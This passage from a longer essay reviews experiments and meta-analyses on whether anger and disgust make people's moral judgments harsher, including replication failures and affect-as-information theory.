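Gerben van Kleef's emotions-as-social-information theory includes reverse appraisal but adds a second route, through observers' own feelings. According to van Kleef (2017), in *Emotions as agents of social influence*, observers can make inferences from another person's emotion, but they may also catch the emotion, or like or dislike the person for showing it. Van Kleef gives the example of someone who arrives half an hour late for a meeting and finds a colleague angry. The latecomer may realize that they should apologize if they think about why the colleague is angry, but otherwise may just feel upset and dislike the colleague. Van Kleef expects inferences to matter more when observers think carefully and consider the emotion appropriate, and feelings to matter more otherwise.

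Affect-as-information can operate on the second route. A friend who catches the man's anger may mistake the feeling for a reaction to him. His anger would then count against him, as the valence version predicts. A friend who considers why he is angry may decide that his foster parents provoked him, as the appraisal version predicts. If van Kleef is right, a hurried friend should be more likely to make the first judgment and an attentive friend the second.

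Unlike affect-as-information, the inferential route doesn't require the friend to feel anything. A calm friend can infer from the man's voice that he feels wronged. This inference takes some understanding of what causes anger, whereas people can find someone irritating without understanding what causes irritation.

Research on negotiation shows why a single emotion can have mixed effects. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2006) found that people formed a favorable impression of opponents who expressed guilt or regret, but demanded just as much from them. Participants took guilt as a sign that the opponent had claimed too much. They liked disappointed opponents less but made larger concessions to them. They apparently judged the person separately from what the person was owed, much as the appraisal version separates a remorseful man's character from his responsibility. Van Kleef still listed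 the separate effects of relief and several other positive emotions as a question for future research.

Van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt (2015), in *Deriving meaning from others’ emotions*, tested the actor's anger and regret more directly. They asked 179 Americans to imagine a friend describing a car accident on the way to a party, without revealing who caused it. Participants read that the friend was angry or regretful, or read nothing about the friend's emotions. They then rated from 1 to 7 how responsible the friend and another person were.

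| | Friend angry | No emotion mentioned | Friend regretful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend responsible | 3.53 | 3.90 | 4.62 |
| Another person responsible | 4.65 | 3.90 | 3.39 |

Anger and regret are both unpleasant, yet they moved the ratings in opposite directions, which the valence version cannot explain. When the friend was angry, participants clearly rated someone else as more responsible, but the drop in the friend's own responsibility was too small to be statistically reliable. Responsibility is only one part of blame, and the participants didn't rate whether anyone had acted wrongly.

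To judge from the man's anger that his foster parents treated him badly, the friend must infer first that the man thinks they wronged him, and then that they did. Van Doorn and colleagues distinguish reverse appraisal, in which observers infer how the other person sees the situation, from social appraisal, in which they use the emotion to form their own view of it. In a third study, about a job interview, participants interpreted a friend's anger as a sign of injustice. Observers can apparently make similar inferences from a bystander's reaction. Heerdink, Koning and colleagues (2019), in *Emotions as guardians of group norms*, found that an onlooker's anger pointed more toward unfairness and harm, relative to impurity, than disgust did.

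### Can the theory fit any result?

The table lists so many conditions that a skeptic may wonder whether any finding could count against the theory. Leonard Martin's experiments had already shown that a good mood can make people stop a task or continue it, depending on the question they ask themselves. Schwarz now treats this as a general principle. He jokingly numbers his theory like software and says that the third version differs from the first partly in its emphasis on the question people are answering. A critic could reply that he revised the theory to accommodate awkward results, and that he can now explain why anger makes people blame someone more or less by assuming they were answering different questions.

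This objection is fair when researchers choose the question after seeing the data. Martin's group avoided the problem by assigning the questions in advance, which allowed them to predict opposite results. Specific emotions allow fewer interpretations than moods, so anger is easier to test than a bad mood. Relief is harder to test, since an experimenter who doesn't say what the man feared can explain almost any result afterward. A fair test of the table therefore has to specify whom the anger is directed at, or what threat has passed, before anyone makes a judgment.

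Whatever the direction of an effect, the theory also predicts when it should disappear. Let E₁ be the difference that a feeling makes to the average judgment when people have no other explanation for it, and let E₂ be the difference it makes when they trace it to an unrelated cause. E₁ should be substantial and E₂ should be close to zero. In the strange-room experiment, students who described no event rated their lives at 8.9. Using that as the baseline, the sad students give

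E₁ = 5.7 − 8.9 = −3.2

E₂ = 8.6 − 8.9 = −0.3.

If the effect had stayed at −3.2 when students blamed the room for their sadness, they could hardly have been using that sadness as evidence. An effect that persists like this would refute the theory's explanation of that judgment. The test is informative only if the feeling initially has an effect and people believe the alternative explanation. People with little other information might overcorrect, giving E₂ the opposite sign from E₁. The theory can account for that reversal, but not for an effect that keeps both its direction and its size.

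Even then, some of the appraisal version's predictions might be correct. Horberg and colleagues propose that an emotion makes a related moral concern more important, so that an angry person cares more about justice. This effect might persist after the person realizes that a parking fine caused the anger, because it doesn't require treating the anger as evidence about the case being judged. They leave the role of attribution to future research. Finding that anger affects judgments of injustice more than judgments of impurity would therefore support the appraisal version without showing that people used their anger as information.

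Researchers can adapt the same test to other people's emotions by giving the judge a different explanation for them. If the friend learns that the man is angry about his car, or is only pretending to be angry, his tone of voice should no longer count in his favor. Similarly, Greenaway and colleagues (2018) found that expressing joy and pride usually made winners seem more competent, but not when the observers had reason to believe the emotion was fake.

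## Whether an angry judge blames more

The friend might arrive at dinner furious about a parking fine and then judge the man harshly for disowning his foster parents. Both versions of the theory predict this, so to tell them apart, experimenters have to compare anger with another emotion that feels just as bad. To find out whether people use their anger as evidence, they also have to remind some participants what caused it. Several teams have made the comparison, but very few have tried the reminder.

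### Anger and other unpleasant emotions

Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards (1993), in *Beyond Simple Pessimism*, compared anger with sadness in five experiments. In the first, angry participants rated events caused by people as more likely than sad participants did, while sad participants gave higher ratings to events caused by circumstances. In the second, angry participants held other people more responsible for an ambiguous social event, while sad participants attributed it more to the situation.

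These results might have had little to do with emotion. Researchers usually make people angry by having them think about someone who behaved badly, and those people may then keep looking for someone to hold responsible. In the third experiment, participants received information about human or situational causes without becoming emotional, and this made no difference to their judgments. In the last two, the researchers induced anger or sadness without mentioning who or what was responsible, and the angry and sad participants again judged differently. One method was to arrange participants' faces into angry or sad expressions without their realizing it (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006, *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*).

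Valence cannot account for these differences, since anger and sadness are both unpleasant. But explaining an event is only a step toward blame, since people can cause misfortunes without doing anything wrong. Comparing angry people with sad people also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the sadness. Small and Lerner (2005) found that angry participants gave less help to welfare recipients than sad participants did, but the gap disappeared when participants had a second mental task to do. The second task changed only the sad participants' choices, so part of the gap apparently came from the extra thinking that sad people do.

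Other comparisons favor the appraisal version. Raghunathan and Pham's *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal* describes a study by Gallagher and Clore (1985) in which angry people assigned someone more blame than fearful people did. In *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000) found that angry participants thought infuriating events, such as a used-car dealer knowingly selling someone a bad car, were more likely than sad participants did, but not sad events, such as a best friend moving away. Dunn and Schweitzer (2005) found that anger reduced people's trust in co-workers and acquaintances who had done nothing to provoke it. Guilt is also unpleasant, but guilty participants were more trusting than angry ones, as one would expect if anger's effect comes from the belief that someone else was in control.

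### When the first offender has been punished

In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed participants a film clip that either made them angry or left them in a neutral state. Participants then judged defendants in fictional tort cases (civil claims for harm), believing this was a separate study. The angry participants blamed the defendants more, punished them more severely, and based their judgments on fewer of the relevant facts. Anger did not make participants more punitive when they expected to justify their decisions to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know.

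Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Rage and reason*, asked whether anger still carries over once justice has been done. They showed three groups of undergraduates a scene from the film *My Bodyguard* in which a man beats up a helpless teenager. Beforehand, they told one group that the attacker had been caught and appropriately punished, told another that he had escaped punishment on a technicality, and told the third nothing about his fate. A fourth group did not see the film.

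The students then read about four people whose recklessness or negligence had harmed someone. One was a valet who knew that a car's parking brake was faulty but left the car at the top of a hill because he was hurrying to park other cars and earn tips. It rolled into a motor scooter, and the rider needed a wheelchair for six months. The students rated how intentionally each person had acted, how much blame and punishment they deserved, and how much compensation the victim should get. Goldberg's team averaged these ratings with two ratings of recklessness to get a punitiveness score.

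Students who saw the film averaged 4.18 for anger on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with 1.56 for those who did not. The attacker's fate made no significant difference to how angry the students were, but it did affect whether the angrier students in a group were also the more punitive ones.

| What students learned about the attacker | Students | Variation in punitiveness that anger explained |
|---|---|---|
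| He escaped punishment | 29 | 51% |
| He was punished | 27 | 3% |
| Nothing | 50 | 1% |
| They did not see the film | 27 | 0% |

The 51% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, which is very high for research of this kind. But it comes from fewer than 30 people, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.45 to 0.86. The difference between the groups is better supported than the exact figure, because allowing the relationship to vary by group explained a further 12% of the variation in punitiveness.

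If Goldberg and colleagues are right, how harshly the friend judges the man may depend on whether the earlier wrongdoer got away with it. A friend who saw a driver smash into a parked car and escape would be harder on the man than one who saw the police arrest the driver, even if both were equally angry.

The experiment has some weaknesses, however. The researchers randomly assigned the news about the attacker, but not how angry students became within each group. Students who already favored tough sentences may have been especially angry to hear that he escaped on a technicality, and they would probably have been hard on the valet anyway. The "anger" score also included disgust, contempt and sadness. The punitiveness score combined blame, penalties and perceived intention, the kind of averaging Malle objects to, so it cannot show which of these judgments anger affected.

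Goldberg and colleagues also conclude that anger over the escape made students indifferent to whether a defendant had meant any harm. In that group, controlling for anger reduced the relationship between perceived intention and punishment of the defendants from 0.43 to 0.26, which was no longer statistically significant. In the group that heard of the punishment, the relationship barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.57. But a sample this small can easily miss a relationship of 0.26. The researchers describe anger as the link between perceived intention and punishment, but the students reported their anger before they read about the defendants, so it is more natural to think that anger increased both ratings.

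### Evidence or a motive to punish

Goldberg and colleagues distinguish their explanation from affect-as-information theory. They argue that an unpunished crime turns people into "intuitive prosecutors", who want to restore justice and so treat the next wrongdoer they come across more harshly. Learning that the attacker was punished satisfies that desire, though the anger remains. If the students had used their anger as evidence about the valet, it should have made them harsher toward him in all three groups that saw the film, because all three were equally angry.

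They also argue that the students could hardly have mistaken anger at the attacker for anger at the valet, since the students knew what had upset them and none guessed the hypothesis. This argument is weaker because, as Schwarz and Clore point out, misattribution doesn't have to be conscious. A student who saw no connection between the two studies could still have brought the feeling from one into the other.

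However, the students had rated 17 emotions between watching the film and reading about the valet, and naming their anger may have stopped it from affecting their later judgments. If so, affect-as-information theory predicts no carryover in any group. Anger did not carry over among students who heard that the attacker was punished or among those who heard nothing, but it did among those who heard that he escaped. Something other than the informational value of anger seems to have affected that last group, perhaps a motive to punish or just a belief that courts are too lenient. Goldberg and colleagues reject the second possibility because no student reported a connection between the film and the cases, but a belief can influence people without their noticing.

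A motive to restore justice is a poor explanation of the facial-expression results, because nobody had been wronged. It is more likely that participants drew an inference from their anger, especially since they did not know why they felt angry and so had no reason to discount the feeling. Both explanations may be right, with people using anger as information when it has no clear cause and being motivated to restore justice when it comes from an unresolved wrong.

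Anger could also make people harsher by making them less thorough. Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer (1994), in *Negative affect and social perception*, found that angry people relied on stereotypes more than sad people did. Lerner and Tiedens attribute such results to the feeling of certainty that comes with anger, which gives people little reason to keep thinking. The weighted average used earlier gave a rating of 5.5. If anger made the friend careless and cut the weight of the facts from 3 to 1, the result would instead be

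(1 × 5 + 1 × 7) / (1 + 1) = 6.

The friend would judge the man more harshly without considering the anger any more informative than before. The effect of having to justify a decision fits this account well, since people who expect to explain themselves have a reason to go back to the facts. But the effect also fits affect-as-information theory, in which other information reduces the influence of feelings, so it doesn't show which mechanism is at work.

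A better test would make some participants angry and then tell half of them that the film tends to leave people irritable for a while. If anger serves as evidence, that half should judge the valet about as leniently as people who never saw the film. None of the experiments on blame described here included this step. Dunn and Schweitzer came closest, finding that emotions no longer affected trust when participants were aware of what had caused them. That supports the theory, but the study measured trust in a co-worker, not blame of a defendant. Lerner and Tiedens acknowledged in 2006 that researchers had fully examined few of the possible mechanisms behind the effects of specific emotions. The original experiments on anger and blame also seem not to have had a large preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their analysis in advance, so their effect sizes deserve some caution,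 given what happened to the early findings on mood and life satisfaction.

### Dilemmas, and anger mixed with disgust

Anger can also make people more permissive. Ugazio, Lamm and Singer (2012) induced anger or disgust in people and asked them to judge several kinds of moral scenario. In dilemmas about whether to harm one person to prevent a greater harm, angry participants found the harmful action more permissible, and disgusted participants found it less so. Ugazio's team had predicted this because anger prompts people to act and disgust prompts them to withdraw. The team found no such effects in scenarios about disgusting behavior or beliefs.

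This is a problem for the valence version, which predicts that both emotions will make judgments harsher. It is less of a problem for the appraisal version's prediction about blame, because these dilemmas concern what someone should do and often contain no wrongdoer to be angry at. Still, the appraisal "someone wronged me" does not explain why harming a stranger would become more acceptable, and a readiness to act explains it better.

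Anger also rarely occurs alone. The scene from *My Bodyguard* tends to produce disgust as well, so some effects that researchers attribute to anger may depend on both emotions. Salerno and Peter-Hagene (2013), in *The Interactive Effect of Anger and Disgust in Moral Outrage and Judgments*, measured the two separately. In their first study, 102 people read about either a sexual assault or church members picketing a military funeral. Anger predicted moral outrage only among people whose disgust was at least 3.94 on a five-point scale, and disgust predicted it only among those whose anger was at least 3.16.

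In the second study, 118 students acted as jurors in a murder case based on a real trial. They saw photographs of knife wounds to the victim's throat and stated how confident they were that the defendant was guilty or not guilty. Angrier jurors felt more outrage and, through it, more confidence in a guilty verdict, but only if their disgust was at least 3.12. The average was 2.20. Disgust had the same indirect link to guilty verdicts regardless of how angry the jurors were.

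Salerno and Peter-Hagene suggest that each emotion makes people rely more on the other. But they did not induce either emotion, and the jurors' verdicts may have caused their feelings. Someone who has decided that the defendant cut the victim's throat has good reason to be angry and disgusted with him, but horror at the wounds is poor evidence of who inflicted them.

### Anger at the act itself

Outside the laboratory, judges are often angry about what they are judging. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (Andersson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered analysis of this integral anger in 56 societies. The 17,774 participants considered violations of social norms, reported which of nine emotions they felt and judged how appropriate various sanctions would be. People who felt anger or disgust were more likely to approve of confronting or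 ostracizing the offender and, to a smaller extent, of gossiping about them. Anger predicted approval of confrontation better than any other emotion.

According to IESE Insight's *The age of sanctions*, an article from the business school of one of the researchers, disgust was linked more to avoidance and ostracism, and this contrast with anger held in all but two countries. The article describes participants as choosing whether to confront, ostracize or gossip, but the study measured what they considered appropriate. Many people who think someone ought to confront a rude customer would not do it themselves.

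The study shows that the association is very widespread and that the kind of unpleasant emotion matters, but it cannot show that anger made anyone more punitive. Avramova and Inbar distinguish between the claim that emotions follow from moral judgments and the stronger claim that emotions amplify them, and the correlations are compatible with either. Someone may be angry because they already think an offender deserves a confrontation. Quigley and Tedeschi (1996) found that anger and blame increased each other. If so, a single correlation combines both effects. People who see a violation as more serious will probably also be angrier about it and more supportive of sanctions, even if their anger does not increase that support.

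Andersson and colleagues also found that emotions and approval of sanctions were more closely linked in people and societies that highly value individual autonomy. IESE Insight explains that people with less guidance from religious or parental authority rely more on their own feelings, which fits affect-as-information theory. The pattern may also have a statistical cause. If a society has firm rules about how to treat offenders, its members will largely agree on which sanctions are appropriate, leaving little variation for anger to predict.

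## Whether a disgusted judge condemns more harshly

Anger is hard to use in tests of affect-as-information theory, because an angry person's harsh judgment could come from the belief that someone did wrong rather than from the feeling itself. Disgust doesn't require that belief, since things like rotten meat can cause it. If the friend sits near the restaurant's garbage bins, feels queasy, and then judges the man more harshly for disowning his foster parents, the queasiness is the more likely cause.

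Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, consider this the great advantage of studying disgust. They distinguish the elicitation hypothesis, that wrongs cause disgust, from the amplification hypothesis, that disgust makes people judge wrongs more harshly. Only the amplification hypothesis matters for the queasy friend. The smell should make the friend harsher about almost anything on the valence version of the theory, but only about acts that could seem impure on the appraisal version, and cutting off two foster parents hardly seems impure.

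### Hypnosis, a bad smell and a bitter drink

Wheatley and Haidt (2005) published the earliest experiment on amplification. They hypnotized people to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read an innocuous word ("take" or "often"), then had them read descriptions of various wrongs, half of which contained the word. Participants rated the same behavior as more immoral when its description included the word. They had little reason to discount the feeling, because nobody expects a word like "take" to cause disgust.

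Simone Schnall, Haidt, Alexander Jordan and Gerald Clore used cruder methods to induce disgust. In their 2008 experiments, people who smelled a novelty "fart spray" rated a range of wrongs as more immoral than people who smelled nothing. Other participants sat at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a clip from the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a revolting toilet for his drugs. They also judged more harshly than control groups, but only if they scored high on "private body consciousness", a tendency to pay attention to sensations inside one's body. In a related study, Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008) had some people wash their hands after watching the toilet scene. Those people judged less harshly than people who didn't wash, apparently because washing relieved their disgust.

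Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) found the largest effects when they gave 57 people a bitter herbal digestive, fruit punch or water and had them rate how wrong six acts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The acts included sleeping with a second cousin, eating one's own dead dog, shoplifting and taking bribes. The researchers excluded three people who guessed the hypothesis, which left 15 in the bitter group, 18 in the fruit punch group and 21 in the water group.

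Psychologists often express the size of such an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The bitter group was harsher than both the water group (d = 1.09) and the fruit punch group (d = 1.22). With a d of 1.09, a randomly chosen member of the bitter group would be harsher than a randomly chosen member of the water group about 78% of the time, compared with 50% if the drink made no difference.

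Eskine's team also reported that the drink affected the 19 political conservatives but not the 25 liberals. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* that it is unclear whether the two groups differed. The liberals also judged more harshly after the bitter drink (d of about 0.74), but there were too few of them for a difference that size to reach statistical significance.

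### Repeating the experiments

Ghelfi's team combined eleven repetitions of the drink experiment from eight universities in the United States and Europe. Each lab registered its methods and analysis in advance, and together they tested 1,137 people, about twenty times as many as the original. The bitter drink disgusted people as intended, with an average disgust rating of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 1.4 for water.

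Their moral judgments barely changed. The average wrongness rating was 70.7 in the bitter group, 68.9 in the water group and 71.3 in the fruit punch group. Individuals in the largest of the eleven studies varied by about 14 points, so an effect as large as the original would have produced a gap of about 15 points. A more sensitive analysis of individual ratings did find that the bitter group was harsher than the water group, by about 3 points. But the fruit punch, which people found pleasant, seems to have had at least as much effect as the bitter drink. If the drinks affected judgments at all, flavor is a better explanation than disgust. The labs recruited only 162 conservatives, who were no more susceptible than liberals.

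Other attempts to repeat the early findings had similar results. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated the hand-washing study with enough people to have a 99% chance of detecting the original effect, and found no difference between people who washed and people who didn't. Schnall objected that there was a ceiling effect: so many participants had chosen the most extreme ratings that the scale left no room for a difference to show. Yarkoni (2014) rejected this objection in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*. In 2016, Johnson and a larger group tested disgust directly in another high-powered study and found no effect on moral judgment and no sign that private body consciousness made a difference.

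David and Olatunji (2011) ran a study similar to Wheatley and Haidt's but without hypnosis. They conditioned people to feel disgusted by the word "part", then put it into half of their descriptions of wrongs. Including the word did not change how people rated the wrongs. In two studies, Case, Oaten and Stevenson (2012) found that people shown disgusting pictures judged no differently from people shown neutral pictures or pictures unpleasant in other ways. In nearly all of these studies that found no effect, the participants reported feeling disgusted, so weak methods of inducing disgust do not explain the results well.

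Some researchers make the stronger claim that disgust can lead people to condemn acts that are not wrong. Landy and Goodwin found 13 experiments on this, with an average effect of 0.21, but the effect was larger in published experiments (0.33) than in unpublished ones (0.14). Jylkkä and colleagues (2021) later reported evidence against the claim in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*.

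### Two meta-analyses, two answers

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. For theirs, Landy and Goodwin searched for every experiment that had induced disgust before or during an unrelated moral judgment, and asked researchers for unpublished data. Across 50 experiments, the average effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. With an effect this small, a randomly chosen disgusted person would be harsher than a randomly chosen control participant about 53% of the time. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it, while Eskine's bitter group had 15.

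The 31 published experiments had an average effect of 0.17, while the 19 unpublished ones averaged 0.03. This pattern suggests publication bias, in which studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Among the published experiments, the small ones tended to show larger effects, which is another sign of this bias. Chance affects small studies more than large ones, but it should make some of their results too high and others too low. If researchers don't publish the low results, the small studies that are published will tend to show large effects.

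Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with a procedure called trim and fill, which estimates how many studies are missing and what the average would be if they were included. Adding ten hypothetical studies to the published ones lowered the average from 0.17 to −0.01. This corrected figure, which people often compare with the 0.11, applies only to the published experiments and depends on a guess about studies nobody has seen. The real unpublished experiments are more convincing evidence, and their average was also close to zero.

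Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper bound because many ways of inducing disgust also give people someone to disapprove of. Viewers of the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the addict, and people at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put them there. The friend may likewise resent the restaurant for the table by the bins, and could be harsher because of that resentment rather than disgust.

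*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion. It combined 101 studies with 18,180 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 in Hedges' g. This measure is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples, so the two sets of figures are on the same scale.

| | Landy and Goodwin | Salvo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
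| Studies | 50 | 101 |
| Unpublished studies | 19 | None |
| Correlational studies | None | 49 |
| Kind of disgust | Induced | Induced in 61 studies, a personality trait in 40 |
| What the studies measured | Moral judgments and punishment | Also political, religious and intergroup attitudes, and guilt |
| Overall effect | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Most comparable figures | 0.17 (published experiments) | 0.30 (induced disgust) |

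Most of the gap comes from which studies Salvo's team included. They used only peer-reviewed work, and 40 of their studies measured how easily disgusted people are in general. Those trait studies averaged 0.54 and raised the overall figure. Studies of induced disgust averaged 0.30, still almost twice Landy and Goodwin's average for published experiments. But at least nine of the "induced" studies must have been correlational rather than experimental, since 49 studies were correlational and only 40 measured traits.

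The choice of studies may explain some of the remaining difference. Salvo's team searched for papers up to October 2021 and included Eskine's original drink experiment, but not the eleven repetitions by Ghelfi and colleagues or the 2016 study by Johnson's group. When a study measured several kinds of wrong, Salvo's team often used only one, chosen partly because of their theory that disgust is tied more to breaking rules than to harming people. Landy and Goodwin averaged across all the kinds.

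Salvo and colleagues found no clear evidence of publication bias, but their test was poorly suited to such a mixed collection of studies. The test checks whether small studies have unusually large effects. The trait studies averaged about 280 participants each, compared with about 115 in the other studies, and they also had larger effects. This would make effects appear to increase with study size for reasons unrelated to publication, and could hide the opposite pattern among the experiments.

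Landy and Goodwin's estimate is the better guide to whether making someone disgusted makes them judge more harshly. The later repetitions of the drink experiment also support a figure near the bottom of their range.

### Schnall's reply

Schnall and her original coauthors replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. According to Ghelfi's team, Schnall's group suggests that disgusting tastes are especially powerful and that disgust has more effect on people who don't see a connection between the feeling and their judgments. Schnall's group also continued to emphasize private body consciousness. On this view, an average across all methods and people will understate the effect disgust can have under the right conditions.

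Landy and Goodwin's own data gave the reply some support. Tastes and smells produced clearly larger effects than pictures or films, while imagining something disgusting had almost no effect. But few experiments used taste or smell, and Eskine's had the largest effect among them. The eleven repetitions tested taste directly, and they suggest that it has no special effect.

It is less settled whether disgust affects some people's moral judgments more than others'. Johnson's 2016 study is evidence against a role for private body consciousness, but Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, cite van Dijk and colleagues (2018) as evidence that disgust does affect judgment when researchers take individual differences into account. Landy and Goodwin left these traits out of their analysis because too few studies had measured them, and they defended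 their reading of the evidence in a rejoinder, *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate* (2015). The primer *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) still treated the debate as unresolved and offered several ways to reconcile the findings.

### Do people use disgust as evidence?

If disgust does make some people harsher, affect-as-information theory predicts that the effect will disappear once they realize what caused the feeling. In a pilot study by Schnall's team, people who put their arms into a gooey substance judged no more harshly than anyone else. The team suggested that the goo was such an obvious source of disgust that people discounted the feeling. Landy and Goodwin object that a mouthful of bitter liquid is also an obvious source of disgust, yet Eskine's experiment, which used one, had one of the largest effects in the literature.

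Salvo's meta-analysis raises a similar problem for the theory. Under the theory, disgust with no particular target should be the easiest to mistake for a reaction to someone's behavior. But in the eight studies that paired such disgust with judgments of other people, the average effect was −0.03. In the twelve where people were disgusted by somebody else and then judged other people, it was 0.68. Disapproval could easily explain the larger effect. However, the studies in each group varied a great deal, and the difference shrank when the most extreme results were excluded.

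Cameron, Payne and Doris (2013) provide better evidence for discounting. They found that disgust made judgments harsher only among people who were bad at telling their own emotions apart. A friend who can distinguish queasiness from indignation is more likely to attribute the queasiness to the bins and leave it out of the judgment. This fits Keltner, Locke and Audrain's earlier finding that naming a bad mood stops it from affecting unrelated judgments. Van Dillen and colleagues (2012) found the effect only in people with poor control of their attention, and Sato and Sugiura (2014) found it only in people who scored low on a measure of mindfulness.

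These results are hard to reconcile with Schnall's finding about private body consciousness, since we might expect people who monitor their bodies closely to also know why they feel sick. A defender of the theory could reply that noticing a feeling makes people use it, while understanding its cause makes them stop. That is plausible, but if researchers test enough personality traits, some group will show an effect by chance.

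Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, repeated Sato and Sugiura's basic comparison with 498 people in Japan. The original effect was 0.88, and theirs ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. Writing online about a disgusting experience did not leave people any more disgusted than writing about an ordinary day at home, so the study provides little evidence about whether disgust makes condemnation harsher.

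Ghelfi's team came closest to testing discounting on a large scale. They asked participants what they thought the study was about, and could classify the answers of 933 people. About 42% had at least partly guessed that the drink might affect their judgments. The average wrongness ratings were:

| | Bitter drink | Water | Fruit punch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not guess | 72.4 | 67.9 | 72.2 |
| Guessed at least partly | 70.4 | 74.0 | 71.3 |

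Comparing the bitter drink with water gives

E₁ = 72.4 − 67.9 = 4.5

E₂ = 70.4 − 74.0 = −3.6.

The first difference is statistically significant and the second is not, but the drink's effect depended reliably on whether people had guessed. The individual averages suggest that people were not discounting their disgust, although the overall pattern resembles discounting, perhaps with some overcorrection. Bitter drinkers who had guessed were only 2 points milder than those who hadn't. The drink's effect changed mostly because water drinkers were 6 points harsher if they had guessed, although they had no disgust to discount. Among people who had not guessed, the bitter drink and fruit punch led to nearly identical ratings. People also gave their guesses after rating how disgusting the drink was, and that question may have given some of them the idea.

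### Imitation vomit and ice water

Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, tested whether any unpleasant feeling makes people harsher. They had 77 students rate wrongs while each kept a gloved hand in lukewarm water, ice water, or a mixture of canned soup, black beans and fried gluten that the experimenters said was vomit. For moderate wrongs, such as lying to a good friend, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 7 was 3.42 with lukewarm water, 3.62 with the fake vomit and 4.08 with ice water. Only the ice water group was significantly harsher than the lukewarm group.

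This seems to favor the valence version, because cold causes discomfort without any thought of contamination or wrongdoing. But ice water had produced a stronger feeling than the vomit, so Olatunji's team ran a second study with 61 students, who wore no gloves and whose feelings were closer in strength across the two conditions. The groups did not differ in how wrong they judged the acts. Students with a hand in the vomit recommended somewhat more punishment for purity violations than for other wrongs, and students with a hand in ice water did the reverse, but neither group's pattern differed significantly from the lukewarm group's.

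Olatunji and colleagues cite affect-as-information theory to explain why the ice water affected judgments of only moderate wrongs. People have less need to consult their feelings when an act is obviously wrong, like murder, or obviously acceptable, like a walk in the park. This explanation is reasonable, but it ignores the source of the discomfort. Someone with a hand in ice water knows why they are uncomfortable and should discount the feeling. If the effect is real, pain may make people harsher by irritating or distracting them, without their treating discomfort as evidence.

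### Ginger, propranolol and perceived harm

Most of these experiments add disgust from an unrelated source. Even if that reliably made judgments harsher, it would not show that disgust normally drives moral judgment. Gray's team compares moral judgment to a bicycle, which goes faster with a strong tailwind but does not run on wind. Another approach is to weaken the feeling that the act itself causes, which Schwarz calls an integral feeling. Because this changes the feeling while the facts stay the same, it also helps with Schwarz's problem that integral feelings are hard to study.

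Tracy and colleagues (2019) gave people ginger, which reduces nausea, and found that they were less disgusted by some purity violations and condemned them less. Gray and colleagues consider the result ambiguous because Tracy's team did not check whether the ginger had reduced nausea, and ginger has other effects on the body. Still, the result suggests that the gut reaction contributes to judgments of these acts, at least when the acts are disgusting.

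Gray's team's theory, the Affective Harm Account, gives such reactions a limited role. It holds that moral judgment depends on how harmful an act seems and on how bad or disgusting it seems. The team calls the second impression an affective appraisal and distinguishes it from visceral arousal, such as a racing heart. In their view, arousal affects moral judgment only by giving affective appraisals more influence, and only when an act is so unusual that people are unsure how harmful it is. Most people know that stealing from a neighbor does harm, but they are less sure whether eating a dog that died naturally harms anyone, so they rely more on their reaction. Affect-as-information theory would predict the same when other information is scarce.

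To test this, the researchers gave 43 young adults propranolol, a beta-blocker that dampens physical arousal, and 47 a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who got which. About two hours later, participants rated how immoral, harmful and "gross" various acts were. The main analysis used seven everyday wrongs, such as cheating in class, and three unusual purity violations: eating a dog, having sex with a corpse and rubbing feces on a Bible.

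Propranolol had no overall effect on how immoral the acts seemed to people, but it did change how closely their moral judgments followed their disgust ratings. The table shows the strength of that relationship, with perceived harm held constant.

| | Placebo | Propranolol |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Unusual purity violations | 0.74 | 0.47 |

In terms of the weighted average used earlier, the drug seems to have reduced the weight of disgust in judgments of the unusual acts. Perceived harm predicted condemnation of both kinds of act, with or without the drug. In the placebo group, the impression of harm seemed to come first for everyday wrongs, since ratings of harm predicted ratings of disgust but not the reverse. For the unusual acts, disgust seemed to come first, since it predicted ratings of harm.

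These results fit affect-as-information theory better than the idea that gut feelings drive all moral judgment, but they are fragile. The drug's special effect on the unusual acts barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and rests on three acts, and the researchers describe their hypotheses as partly exploratory. A stronger relationship between two ratings also doesn't prove that one caused the other. In the only earlier study of propranolol and moral judgment, Terbeck and colleagues (2013) expected the drug to make people more willing to accept direct harm for a greater good, but it made them less willing.

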